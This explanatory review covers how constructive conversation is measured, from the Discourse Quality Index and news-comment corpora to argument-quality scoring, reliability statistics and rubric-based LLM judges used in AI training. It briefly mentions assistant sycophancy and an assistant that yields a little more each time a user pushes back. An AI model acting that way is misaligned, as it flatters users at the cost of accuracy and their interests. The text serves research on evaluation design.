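# Measuring constructive conversation for AI training and evaluation

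## What it takes to measure constructive conversation

A contribution is constructive if, overall, it helps a conversation along. Researchers measure constructiveness by scoring text, such as a comment under a news article, a speech in parliament or a chatbot's reply. Because constructiveness is broad, most of them score narrower qualities instead: whether a speaker gives reasons, stays civil, shows curiosity about the other side, or acknowledges what the other person has said. They disagree about which of these qualities belong to constructiveness and how much each should count, partly because three research traditions came to the problem with different questions.

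Deliberation studies, a field of political science, examine how far real public talk meets the ideal of deliberative democracy, in which citizens settle common questions by discussing them as equals and giving one another reasons. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) breaks this ideal into four dimensions: rationality (people exchange arguments), interactivity (they listen and respond), equality (everyone has the same chance to take part) and civility (they treat each other with respect). The best-known instrument is the Discourse Quality Index, a 2003 coding scheme for political speeches, but there are many others. *Research Methods in Deliberative Democracy* (Ercan, Asenbaum and colleagues, 2022) collects thirty-one methods for studying deliberation. *Conceptualising and measuring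 deliberative quality* (Bitonti and Gherghina) notes that the tools for measuring deliberative quality rest on different normative assumptions and work at different levels of analysis, which makes their results hard to compare. A low score in this tradition means that the talk fell short of a democratic norm, not necessarily that it went badly for the people in it.

Moderators at newspapers and platforms decide which comments to remove. Most of the classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that researchers have built for social media also detect unwanted content, as Lukito, Chen and colleagues (2024) observe in *Comparing a BERT Classifier and a GPT classifier for Detecting Connective Language*. Moderators now also promote comments they like. *Hybrid moderation in the newsroom* (2023) gives as examples the New York Times Picks, the Guardian Picks and the featured posts of the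 Dutch site NU.nl, which the outlets describe in words such as "substantiated" and "respectful". These picks give researchers a ready supply of comments that a professional judged to be good, but they also reflect the editors' other preferences. *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (2024) found that journalists favoured positive comments, comments with more sentences and, beyond the text itself, commenters with many followers.

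Research on argument quality comes mostly from computational linguistics. Its central question is "what makes an argument good", as Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) put it in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*. An argument has logical quality, or cogency, if its premises are believable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. It has rhetorical quality if it persuades its audience, and dialectical quality if it helps people resolve a disagreement. A demagogue's speech may be very persuasive but poor in the other two respects, which is why *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) has models compare arguments on each kind of quality separately. Romberg and colleagues found 103 datasets of scored arguments. Persuasion attracted particular interest, more than dialectical quality, which is the kind closest to conversation.

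### Scores that report and scores that train

AI assistants talk with people about politics, illness and family quarrels, and developers can't check much of what they say as they would check a proof or run a program. For example, there is no correct answer to look up when judging whether a reply to an angry user was constructive. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that AI developers now face the problem social scientists have long had with concepts like ideology and democracy, because such concepts are abstract, people disagree about what they mean, and no one can measure them directly. This makes scores that researchers have already tried on human conversation look attractive.

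A developer can use such a score for evaluation or for training. In an evaluation, the developer scores a model's replies and reports the result without changing the model. In training, the developer uses the score to adjust the model's parameters so that its later replies score higher.

In either case the rater is often an LLM judge, a large language model that scores text against written criteria in its prompt. It costs far less than a human rater, but someone still has to check its scores against people's. A rubric is a list of written criteria for scoring a reply. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each prompt its own rubric of 7 to 20 items, labeled from "Essential" to "Pitfall". During training, the model produces many replies, the judge or another scorer gives each one a number called a reward, and the training procedure makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

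One rubric can serve both evaluation and training. *Autorubric* (2026) presents a framework for evaluating models and reuses its scores as a reward. The judging cost about $12 for fifty training steps. An error in the rubric has different effects in each use. If a civility score favours long replies, an evaluation that relies on it misinforms its readers, while training on it produces a model that writes longer replies. According to *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), rubrics often contain criteria that overlap, blend several qualities or favour the wrong reply, and these faults make judges less accurate and rewards worse. Evaluations also steer models, though less directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, help determine which improvements developers consider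 useful.

### From a construct to a score

Civility is an example of a construct, a quality that one wants to measure but can only infer from things one can observe, such as an insult, a "please" or a sentence in capitals. An operationalization is a rule for scoring a construct using something observable. One operationalization of civility is to count the insults in each comment. Another is to have two trained students mark each comment as civil or uncivil using a codebook, which contains the raters' written instructions for assigning scores.

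Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often jump from a loose concept straight to a measuring instrument, which makes it hard to know exactly what the resulting number measures. They want researchers to write down an explicit definition first, a step they call systematization. For incivility, this would mean deciding whether to count sarcasm, swearing at nobody in particular, or politely worded contempt for a whole group. A written definition also lets people without technical training challenge what is being measured, which few of them could do by examining a classifier.

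Reliability is how far independent raters, human or machine, give the same text the same score. If two students use the same codebook and only one marks a comment uncivil, the comment's score depends on who read it. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) calls reliability a necessary but not sufficient condition for correct labels. Two students who both take every disagreement for rudeness will agree perfectly, but both will mislabel polite disagreement. A program that counts swear words is even more consistent, because it gives the same comment the same count every time.

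Low reliability may mean that the codebook is vague or the raters careless, but it may also mean that people judge the quality being measured differently. Romberg and colleagues report that agreement on argument quality is generally moderate, and that researchers commonly attribute this to the subjective nature of the task. They recommend keeping the individual ratings instead of merging them into one supposedly true label. If older and younger raters disagree about whether swearing is uncivil, a majority vote hides the disagreement and makes the label look more certain than it is.

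Construct validity is how far a measure captures the construct it is named after rather than something else. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes random error as making a measure unreliable and systematic error as making it invalid. The swear-word counter makes systematic errors, such as flagging a friendly "damn good point" and passing "people like you should not be allowed to vote".

Researchers can check a measure's construct validity in several ways. They can ask whether the measure covers every important part of the construct. Lukito and colleagues criticize most research on civil discussion for measuring only incivility, although a comment without uncivil language is not necessarily civil. Researchers can also test whether a civility score correlates with other, well-tested measures of civility and is distinct from measures of other things. A score that drops whenever one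 commenter disagrees with another partly measures agreement. Such checks are not routine in AI research. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity.

Criterion validity is how well a measure predicts a relevant outcome outside the text. For civility, the outcome might be whether people trust each other more after the exchange, or whether a reader's attitude to the other side softens. Wallach and colleagues call much the same idea predictive validity. A score could measure civility accurately and still fail to predict the outcome, if civility had no effect on it. This is a weakness in research on human conversation. Gillespie and Goddard (2023) reviewed 123 text indicators in *Textual indicators of deliberative dialogue* and judged their criterion validity low.

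A measure that has these properties in one context may lack them in another. Wallach and colleagues hold that researchers must re-examine validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context. Researchers change the context when they apply a civility score for newspaper comments to an AI assistant's replies, or when they use an evaluation score as a reward.

### Why raw agreement misleads

The obvious measure of reliability, how often two raters agree, can be misleading when the behavior they are looking for is rare. Suppose two raters read the same 100 comments and each marks 5 as uncivil, with no overlap. They agree on the 90 comments that neither marked, so their agreement is 90%, even though they never agreed that a comment was uncivil.

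Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance, brings the problem out. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement one would expect if each coder handed out the same number of labels at random. Each coder calls 95% of the comments civil, so both would call a given comment civil by chance with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Both would call it uncivil with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Chance agreement is therefore 0.905, and kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the largest possible agreement above chance:

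κ = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05

The coders did slightly worse than random labelling would have. Raw agreement is more misleading when a label is rarer. Artstein gives the example of a text with over 19,000 words and symbols, of which about 200 belong to the category of interest. Two annotators who picked entirely different sets of 200 would still agree on 98% of the text.

The same gap appears with LLM judges. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an LLM judge and a human researcher looked for sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. They agreed in 94.7% of cases, but kappa was 0.64. A variant of kappa called PABAK was 0.90 on the same data, because for a yes-or-no label it sets chance agreement at one half, however rare the label is. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff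 (2007) argue that rare categories inflate statistics built this way.

The reliability statistic from here on is the one they recommend, Krippendorff's alpha. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a short formula for two coders and a yes-or-no label. Alpha is 1 minus a fraction whose numerator is the number of comments on which the coders differ times one less than the total number of labels, and whose denominator is the product of the two label counts. The coders above gave 200 labels, 190 civil and 10 uncivil, and differed on 10 comments, so alpha is 1 − (10 × 199) / (190 × 10), again about −0.05. The table compares that case with three others, each with 100 comments.

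| Comments marked uncivil by each coder | Marked by both | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 5 and 5 | 4 | 98% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 50 and 50 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 and 50 | 5 | 55% | 0.10 | −0.12 |

Raw agreement of 90% can therefore occur with no reliability or with a good deal of it, depending on how common incivility is in the sample. Kappa and alpha diverge in the bottom row, where one coder marks ten times as many comments as the other. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each coder's own rate of marking comments, and is a little above zero here. Alpha pools the labels, so the difference in rates counts as disagreement, which is appropriate if the score should not depend on who did the rating.

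Alpha is also more practical than kappa, which is limited to two raters and unordered categories. Alpha works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with ordered scales, where it counts a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five readers rated the tone of newspaper articles on a four-point scale. Alpha was 0.76 when the calculation took the order of the scale into account and 0.48 when it didn't.

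The threshold for an acceptable alpha is a convention. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) applies Krippendorff's customary cut-offs to AI raters, under which 0.80 and above counts as reliable, 0.67 to 0.79 as tentative, and anything lower as unreliable. But a high alpha can overstate how reliable a measure is. Artstein imagines two people guessing the weights of elephants and mice. They may be very bad at telling a heavy elephant from a light one, or a heavy mouse from a light one, and still agree almost perfectly overall because both know that elephants weigh more than mice. For the same reason, a sample that mixes death threats with thank-you notes will produce a high alpha for civility, even if raters disagree about the ordinary comments in between, which are most of what a moderator or an AI developer has to judge.

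### The unit of analysis

The unit of analysis is the text that receives one score, which can be a single comment, one person's turn in a conversation, or a whole exchange. This choice affects what a rater can judge. "Sure, great idea" is civil as a lone comment but may be plainly sarcastic when read after the previous turn. A rater also can't tell whether someone listened without seeing what the other person said. Argument-quality research makes this distinction in its definitions, where cogency concerns individual arguments and dialectical quality concerns their role in a discussion.

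The choice of unit also affects the statistics. Hayes and Krippendorff require that the units in a reliability test be independent of each other, and turns in one quarrel are not, because one rude turn makes another more likely. Anyone who scores a conversation by its turns also needs a rule for combining the turn scores. An exchange with nine polite turns and one slur is fairly civil if the scores are averaged, but uncivil if the worst turn sets the score. The rule is part of the operationalization, and two studies that score turns identically can reach opposite conclusions if their rules differ.

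Measuring conversations with an AI assistant is further complicated because the developer trains only one of the two speakers. A score for the whole conversation mixes the assistant's conduct with the user's, so a courteous assistant will sometimes get a low score for civility because the user is furious. Scoring each reply separately avoids this problem but misses patterns that develop over several replies. If an assistant gives in a little more each time the user pushes back, each reply may look reasonable on its own, and rewarding replies individually would not discourage that pattern.

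## Two meanings of a constructive contribution

Researchers use the word "constructive" for two different qualities. In studies of parliament it means seeking agreement, so a constructive speaker looks for a solution that the other side could accept. In comment moderation it means adding something worthwhile, such as a reason, a fact or a relevant experience, whether or not the writer seeks agreement. Many contributions do both, but when a contribution does only one, its score depends on which meaning the researchers used.

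### Seeking agreement in the Discourse Quality Index

The parliamentary meaning is the one used in the Discourse Quality Index, or DQI. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) bases the index on the discourse ethics of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. On this theory, a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect accepts its consequences, including the bad ones. Nobody can impose that acceptance, so people have to seek agreement by giving and criticizing reasons. Steenbergen and colleagues add that consensus is only an aim, since politicians often can't reach it, but speakers should at least try to find a compromise both sides can accept.

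They set four requirements for a measure of discourse. It should rest on a theory, because otherwise it lacks construct validity. It should also capture behavior that coders can observe, work in many settings, and be reliable. They knew of two earlier attempts, one on German newspaper coverage of abortion and one on a dispute over a waste incinerator, and neither had been tested for reliability.

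The unit of analysis is a speech, meaning what one person says at one point in a debate. An interruption counts as a separate speech. Coders score only the parts that contain a demand, which is a proposal about what the parliament should or should not decide. They leave out clarifying questions and remarks unrelated to the debate. They judge each speech with a demand in seven categories, which follow Habermas's rules for good discourse.

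| Rule of discourse ethics | DQI category | What coders judge |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone may take part | Participation | Whether interruptions disturb the speaker |
| Speakers justify their claims | Level of justification | How complete the reasons are |
| Speakers consider the common good | Content of justifications | Whether the reasons appeal to group interests, the common good or both |
| Speakers respect others | Respect toward groups | Attitude to the people a policy would help |
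| | Respect toward demands | Attitude to other speakers' proposals |
| | Respect toward counterarguments | Whether and how the speaker takes up opposing arguments |
| Speakers aim at consensus | Constructive politics | Whether the speaker attempts a compromise |
| Speakers are sincere | None | |

Constructive politics has three codes. Coders give a 0, for "positional politics", to speakers who stick to their positions and attempt no compromise. They give a 1 for a mediating proposal that belongs on another agenda. In 1996 a Republican in the US House of Representatives opposed a higher minimum wage and suggested a larger tax credit for low earners instead. The tax code was not under debate, so this would get a 1. A mediating proposal that fits the current agenda gets a 2. For example, in 1997 the Labour MP Michael Foster argued for a ban on hunting with dogs but proposed an exemption for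 flushing out foxes to meet the concerns of Welsh sheep farmers.

These codes record offers, so a speaker who simply adopts the other side's view has no obvious place on the scale, even though deliberative theorists want people to be willing to change their minds.

### A debate without a compromise

Steenbergen and colleagues tried the index on a five-hour debate about women's issues in the British House of Commons on 27 February 1998. Two of the four authors, Jürg Steiner and Marco Steenbergen, coded it independently. They identified the same 56 speeches as containing a demand, and each made nine judgments per speech, three of them about the content of justifications. They agreed on 461 of the 504 judgments (91.5%).

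That figure is somewhat inflated. Every speech got the same code on three of the nine judgments, which accounts for 168 of the agreements. On the other six, the coders agreed in 293 of 336 cases, or 87%, and kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.84. Steiner and Steenbergen had also helped to design the scheme, so coders who had only the codebook might agree less often.

Constructive politics was one of the judgments that never varied, with both coders scoring all 56 speeches 0. Their perfect agreement means that neither saw a compromise anywhere in the debate. It doesn't show whether they would agree on which proposals are mediating or which fit the agenda, because nobody made such a proposal. Kappa can't be computed here because chance agreement is already 100%.

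The political setting may explain the zeros. The Conservatives were in opposition for the first time since 1979. Steenbergen and colleagues suggest that both parties may have wanted to stress their differences, though they say this about another of their results. The speeches still averaged 4.0 out of 6 on a combined score for justification, appeals to the common good and respect toward groups, so a debate can do fairly well on most of what the DQI measures without anyone seeking agreement. The category may be more informative in parliaments where parties have to bargain. The later book *Deliberative Politics in Action* applied the index to debates in Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States.

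The index has no category for sincerity (Habermas's "authenticity"), which requires speakers not to deceive others about their intentions. Steenbergen and colleagues consider it important but left it out because coders would have to compare what speakers say with what they really want, which coders can't observe. Guessing would introduce large errors, possibly systematic ones. If coders trusted their own party's politicians more, for instance, that party would score higher for reasons unrelated to its speeches. Steenbergen and colleagues suggest that coders record their impressions of sincerity in separate notes.

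This omission matters especially for constructive politics, because an MP who offers a compromise only to split the opposing party gets the same score of 2 as one who offers it sincerely.

### Adding something worthwhile to a comment section

Moderators of newspaper comment sections, by contrast, want to know which comments are worth showing to other readers. Commenters don't have to reach a decision, and many comments contain no demand that a DQI coder could score. *Classifying Constructive Comments* (Kolhatkar, Thain and colleagues, 2020) defines constructive comments as "high-quality comments that make a contribution to the conversation". The definition is based partly on an earlier survey, in which internet users described constructive comments as civil, relevant to the article, aimed at specific points and backed by appropriate evidence.

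The Constructive Comments Corpus contains 12,000 comments on opinion articles in the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*. Three to five crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, read each comment and the article it responded to. They judged whether the comment was constructive overall and ticked any of ten sub-characteristics that applied. Five count in a comment's favour: it offers a solution, addresses specific points, gives evidence, tells a personal story, or adds something substantial and encourages dialogue. The other five count against it: it is irrelevant, disrespectful of others' views, unsubstantial, sarcastic or provocative. For 6,516 of the comments, a majority of the workers who read the comment found it constructive.

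Kolhatkar and colleagues then estimated how strongly each sub-characteristic predicted the overall judgment. The strongest negative predictors were being unsubstantial (a coefficient of −1.17) and being irrelevant (−0.84). The strongest positive predictors were encouraging dialogue (0.77) and offering a solution (0.74). Disrespect (−0.39) and provocation (−0.38) were much weaker predictors, so the workers seem to have cared more about substance than manners. However, the same people answered all the questions in one sitting, and ticking "unsubstantial" may have nudged them toward "not constructive".

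Krippendorff's alpha for the overall judgment was 0.71, which supports only tentative conclusions by the usual cut-offs but is well above the 0.49 for an earlier, smaller set of comments. A professional moderator labelled 100 of the comments and agreed with the crowd on 87. The crowd, but not the moderator, found most of the other 13 constructive.

Raters might call a comment constructive because they agree with it, and agreement and constructiveness did correlate at 0.56. To check this, Kolhatkar and colleagues took comments that at least one worker agreed with and at least one disagreed with, and compared the constructiveness labels from one worker on each side. The two workers gave the same label 81% of the time, with an alpha of 0.57. So constructiveness is more than agreement with the rater, although raters judge it less reliably when they disagree about the comment's opinion.

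Length is a harder problem. The number of words in a comment correlated at 0.65 with the constructive label. A classifier that used only four measures of length, such as the number of words and sentences, reached an F1 score of 0.93, as good as the best neural networks in the study, which processed the text itself. (F1 combines the share of the classifier's selections that are correct with the share of constructive comments it finds, and 1 is perfect.) Length is partly a legitimate signal, because people with something to contribute tend to write more. But a classifier that used only length would also promote long comments with nothing in them, and its F1 fell to 0.82 on comments from *The New York Times* and Yahoo News. One type of neural network, a convolutional network, depended less on length and still reached 0.92 on the original corpus.

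### Constructive and toxic at once

Constructiveness and toxicity are largely separate qualities, so moderators can't find constructive comments by removing the toxic ones. Kolhatkar and Taboada (2017), in *Constructive Language in News Comments*, found that 17.89% of constructive comments were toxic, compared with 21.42% of non-constructive ones. In the larger corpus, the correlation between constructiveness and the scores of Perspective, a program that rates toxicity, was −0.02.

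Kolhatkar and colleagues give an example of a comment that is both constructive and toxic. It insults Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, then argues that a party that wants a woman to win should nominate one who outshines the man. The argument is a contribution, but few editors would want to feature the comment. At the other extreme, "Another wonderful read!" is polite but adds nothing. The near-zero correlation between constructiveness and toxicity may not hold everywhere. *The Globe and Mail* had already moderated these comments, so the corpus contains few very toxic ones, and a platform with more abuse might show a clearer negative relationship.

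### Good threads

A comment may also be worthwhile because of the discussion it belongs to. *Finding Good Conversations Online* (Napoles, Tetreault and colleagues, 2017) scored whole threads, each made up of a comment and its replies. It collected labels for 2,400 threads from Yahoo News and 1,000 from debate forums. It looked for "ERICs", or engaging, respectful and/or informative conversations, in which people exchange ideas somewhat respectfully, try to start a dialogue or persuade, and bring in new information or perspectives.

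This definition doesn't require participants to agree. In one thread that annotators labelled constructive, commenters argue about corporate taxes throughout, and the last one tells an opponent to wake up. Annotators labelled another thread, about immigrants and assimilation, not constructive. Its participants also disagree throughout, but they drift off topic and end up declaring each other's opinions invalid. Across the Yahoo threads, controversial comments were more common in constructive threads than in others.

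Some good threads have nothing to compromise about. *Automatically Identifying Good Conversations Online (Yes, They Do Exist!)* (Napoles, Pappu and Tetreault, 2017) gives the example of a commenter who finds it suspicious that a celebrity's body was cremated within three days. Two replies help without conceding anything. One suggests a religious reason, and the other points out that tissue samples from the autopsy will still exist.

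Whole threads were harder for annotators to judge than single comments were for the crowd workers. Agreement (alpha) on the constructive label for the Yahoo threads was 0.48 among trained annotators and 0.52 among untrained ones. When both groups labeled the same 300 threads, their majority labels matched on only 61%. Random guessing would have produced a match on about half, since about half of the Yahoo threads were labeled constructive. The training sessions may have taught annotators a notion of constructiveness that the written definition doesn't convey.

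### What editors and readers pick

Moderators at *The New York Times* choose some comments as NYT Picks. According to the newspaper's *The Comments Section*, these may include personal anecdotes, thoughtful insights, great questions or relevant expertise. The picks should also reflect the "breadth, depth and diversity" of the conversation. Diversity is a property of the whole selection, so moderators may pass over an excellent comment because they have already picked one that makes the same point.

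This makes the unpicked comments a poor sample of bad ones. Wang and Diakopoulos (2021), in *The Role of New York Times Picks in Comment Quality and Engagement*, collected more than 13 million published comments, of which 2.5% were picks. About four-fifths of the articles had no picks. The researchers asked crowd workers to rate 100 picks and 100 other comments from 1 to 5, using criteria modelled on the newspaper's own guidelines. The picks averaged 3.80, clearly but modestly higher than the 3.10 average for the others.

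Alpha for these ratings was 0.50. It rose to 0.77 when Wang and Diakopoulos dropped the highest and lowest of the five ratings for each comment. But dropping them removes much of the disagreement alpha is meant to measure, so 0.50 better reflects how much the raters agreed.

Picks may encourage slightly better comments. Wang and Diakopoulos trained a model to estimate the probability that a comment would become a pick, and used it as a quality score. The median score rose from 0.353 for the comment before a writer's first pick to 0.363 for the one after it, but the gain had disappeared by the sixth comment after the pick. Writers of similar comments who received no pick showed no such rise. The data are observational, so they can't prove that the picks caused it.

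*The New York Times* also shows Reader Picks, the comments that readers recommend most. *The comment gap* compared 563 comments from the newspaper's list with 400 from the readers' list and found that the two coincided only 17.2% of the time. Readers rewarded direct and confrontational comments, while journalists preferred conciliatory, articulate and diverse ones. The journalists' preference for conciliation brings their picks closer to the parliamentary meaning of constructive, even though the newspaper's description of its picks doesn't mention conciliation.

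The gap was smaller at the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*. *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* compared the comments that editors had pinned to the top of 1,511 discussions with those that got the most upvotes, and found an average overlap of 59.5%. The true difference in taste is probably larger, because readers are more likely to see a pinned comment and vote for it, and editors may notice comments that are already popular. Compared with readers, editors favoured comments with a more varied vocabulary.

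Votes don't identify good conversations either. Napoles and colleagues found no correlation between Yahoo users' thumbs up or down and whether a thread was constructive. Upvotes, editors' picks and crowd workers' labels would give a developer three different training targets, although people might call all three "constructive".

### A comment that refuses to compromise

Suppose a council plans to build 200 homes on a riverside meadow. In a comment under a news article about the plan, a resident writes that the council should build none. The resident explains that the meadow soaks up water that would otherwise run into the streets below, and that the river has flooded their kitchen in two of the past ten winters. They say even 100 homes would seal too much of the ground, so no number is acceptable.

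This comment gets a 0 on the constructive-politics scale because the resident holds to one position and rejects the obvious compromise in advance. It should do well by the standards of the Constructive Comments Corpus, since it is relevant, makes a specific point, and offers evidence and a personal story. A strict rater might object that it doesn't encourage dialogue, but another commenter could easily reply, for instance by asking whether drainage would solve the problem.

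Suppose someone else writes, "Just build 100 and everyone's happy." This is a mediating proposal that fits the agenda, so it gets a 2, the highest score for constructive politics, and ranks above the first comment. A moderator would probably find it unsubstantial and rank it below the first comment, because it gives no reason to think that 100 homes would be safe or that anyone would be happy.

The resident would do better on the full DQI than on its constructive-politics category alone, because coders would also credit the reasons. But the total score would not settle which comment is more constructive, because that depends on what the score is for. A mediator trying to get a plan through the council may need offers of compromise, while a reader deciding what to think about the meadow learns more from the resident. If the resident is right about the flooding, a compromise would still flood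 people's homes.

Raters sometimes mix the two meanings. One comment in Kolhatkar and colleagues' corpus reads, "Any kind of segregation is abhorrent and cannot be accepted." The crowd labelled it constructive, but the professional moderator did not, objecting that it was short, offered no solution and left no room for other views. The first two objections are about how much the comment adds, while the third is closer to a complaint that its writer refuses to seek agreement.

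Language models can also confuse the two meanings. In *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online*, Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues (2024) showed 103 people in India and the United States pairs of comments on homophobic or Islamophobic threads. Both comments in a pair took the same side, but one argued from claims and evidence while the other weighed opposing views and looked for a middle ground. People tended to choose the balanced comment as more constructive, and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced, was 2.46 times more likely than people to do so. When explaining their choices, people put more weight on logic and facts, while GPT-4 put more on politeness and the inclusion of contrasting views. An LLM judge told only to look for "constructive" replies may therefore reward balance even when the developer wanted arguments based on evidence.

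A developer can avoid some of this by spelling out the criteria. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for language models that review scientific papers, splits each review into comments and has a model rate each comment from 0 to 2 on whether it is actionable, whether it is specific, whether it is justified, whether it offers a solution and whether its tone is professional. The benchmark adds up the five ratings, divides by 10 to get a score between 0 and 1, and averages the scores of all the comments in the review. None of the five criteria concerns agreement with the paper's authors, so a reviewer who recommends rejection and never softens that view can still get a perfect score for constructiveness.

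## Reasoning and the quality of arguments

Nearly every measure of constructiveness gives credit for reasoning, but "reasoning" can mean giving any reason, showing how the reason supports the conclusion, or giving a good reason. Behrendt and colleagues combine these when they describe rationality as the "logical and evidence-based justification of positions", but an argument can do some of these without the others. For example, "Ban this hay fever drug, it's made in a factory" gives a reason but doesn't show how the reason supports a ban. "Ban it, because it causes strokes and hay fever isn't worth dying for" does show this, but the reason is good only if the drug does cause strokes.

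### Counting complete inferences

The Discourse Quality Index measures whether speakers give reasons and link them to their conclusions. Coders rate a speech's level of justification from 0 to 3. A speech gets a 0 if the speaker makes a demand without giving a reason, and a 1 if the speaker gives a reason but doesn't link it to the demand, or offers only illustrations. It gets a 2 if it contains one complete inference, which explains why the demand would bring about or prevent something, even if it also contains incomplete ones. It gets a 3 if it contains two complete inferences, whether they support the same demand or different ones. *Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale* (Bosley, 2024) gave language models a codebook that adds a 4 for speeches that also develop one justification in depth.

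Here is how the original scale would apply to four invented statements about a street called Mill Road.

| Statement | Code | Reason for the code |
|---|---|---|
| "The council should cut the speed limit on Mill Road to 20." | 0 | No reason |
| "The council should cut the limit to 20. There's a school on Mill Road." | 1 | A reason, but no stated link |
| "The council should cut the limit to 20. Drivers could stop sooner when a child runs out, so fewer children would get hurt." | 2 | One complete inference |
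| "The council should cut the limit to 20. Drivers could stop sooner when a child runs out, so fewer children would get hurt. Slower cars are also quieter, so residents would sleep better." | 3 | Two complete inferences |

The second statement could also get a 2, because Steenbergen and colleagues accept an unstated link if there is no reasonable doubt that everyone in the debate understands it. Most people can see why a school is a reason to slow the traffic.

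The coding scheme's own examples from the House of Commons show how small the difference is between a 1 and a 2. The Conservative MP Jacqui Lait suggested that if parents didn't need receipts to claim a childcare allowance, they could spend the money on washing machines. She got a 1 because she gave no argument or evidence for this. The Liberal Democrat David Rendel said that taxing men and women separately would help women find the courage to leave abusive households. He gave no evidence either, but got a 2 for making a complete inference. Another coder could reasonably have given both speakers the same code.

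The scale also doesn't measure whether the premises are true. Suppose someone argues that cars give off no exhaust below 25 miles per hour, so a limit of 20 would spare the pupils all exhaust from Mill Road if drivers kept to it. This argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premise is, but the premise is false. It still gets a 2, the same as the argument about stopping sooner, and a second false benefit would raise it to a 3. Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge that the index leaves out the substance of arguments, which, like sincerity, they leave to the coders' notes.

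### Sound, cogent and persuasive arguments

Researchers who study argument quality do assess whether the reasons people give are good. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) combined earlier theories into what is now the field's most widely used taxonomy. It divides overall quality into three branches, with eleven sub-dimensions in total. Those labelled "local" concern a single argument, and those labelled "global" concern what the argument contributes to the discussion as a whole.

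| Branch | Sub-dimension | What a good argument does | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency (logical), 0.44 | Local acceptability | Uses premises that are rationally worthy of belief | 0.46 |
| | Local relevance | Uses premises that bear on the conclusion | 0.47 |
| | Local sufficiency | Gives enough support to make the conclusion rational | 0.44 |
| Effectiveness (rhetorical), 0.45 | Credibility | Makes its author worth believing | 0.37 |
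| | Emotional appeal | Stirs emotions that make the audience more open to it | 0.26 |
| | Clarity | Avoids ambiguity, needless complexity and digression | 0.35 |
| | Appropriateness | Uses language that suits the issue | 0.36 |
| | Arrangement | Puts its parts in the right order | 0.39 |
| Reasonableness (dialectical), 0.50 | Global acceptability | Raises points the audience accepts as fit to raise, in an acceptable way | 0.44 |
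| | Global relevance | Helps people reach a conclusion on the issue | 0.42 |
| | Global sufficiency | Rebuts the objections one could expect | 0.27 |

The alphas come from 304 short texts from debate websites, which three researchers scored from 1 to 3 on every dimension. Each alpha somewhat overstates how well the three agreed, because it is calculated only from the scores of the two who agreed most on that dimension. In a pilot with seven researchers and simpler guidelines, no dimension had an alpha above 0.22.

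Cogency is weaker than soundness, the standard of formal logic. A sound argument is valid and has true premises. Wachsmuth and colleagues follow theorists who replace truth with acceptability, because the truth of a premise is often unclear. A rater who knows how engines work would mark the exhaust argument down on local acceptability, while one who doesn't might find it cogent, so a high cogency score doesn't mean that anyone checked the facts.

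Effectiveness, which means persuading the audience, is in theory separate from cogency, but the researchers' scores for the two correlated at 0.81. This may be because good reasons persuade people, or because the same person scored both qualities for each text and an overall impression influenced both scores. The researchers judged how persuasive each text was but didn't measure whether it changed anyone's mind.

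Rebuttal was rare. On global sufficiency, the majority gave 231 of the 304 texts the lowest score and only one the highest. That text opposed a ban on plastic water bottles and answered the obvious objection about plastic by pointing to compostable bottles. The lack of rebuttal may reflect the format more than how people answer each other in conversation, because a debate website collects separate statements for and against.

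### Single ratings and comparisons

A rater can score one argument at a time or say which of two is better. To score a single argument, raters must rely on their own standards of what counts as good, and those standards differ. Comparing two arguments avoids that problem but takes far more judgments, since 1,000 arguments make 499,500 pairs.

Toledo, Gretz and colleagues at IBM tried both methods in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019). They collected about 6,300 arguments on 11 controversial subjects, such as vaccination and social media. For single ratings, crowd workers said whether they would recommend that a friend use the argument "as is" in a speech, regardless of their own opinion. For comparisons, they chose which of two arguments on the same side most people would prefer. Agreement between workers, measured by average kappa, was 0.10 for single ratings and 0.42 for comparisons.

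Part of this difference comes from the choice of pairs. Each pair combined two arguments whose individual ratings differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which excluded close calls. Workers also answered slightly different questions, and predicting what most people prefer invites more agreement than saying what one would recommend oneself. Still, the two methods ranked the arguments in the same order in 75% of pairs.

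Researchers can turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument a strength γ and sets the probability that argument *i* beats argument *j* at

P(*i* beats *j*) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

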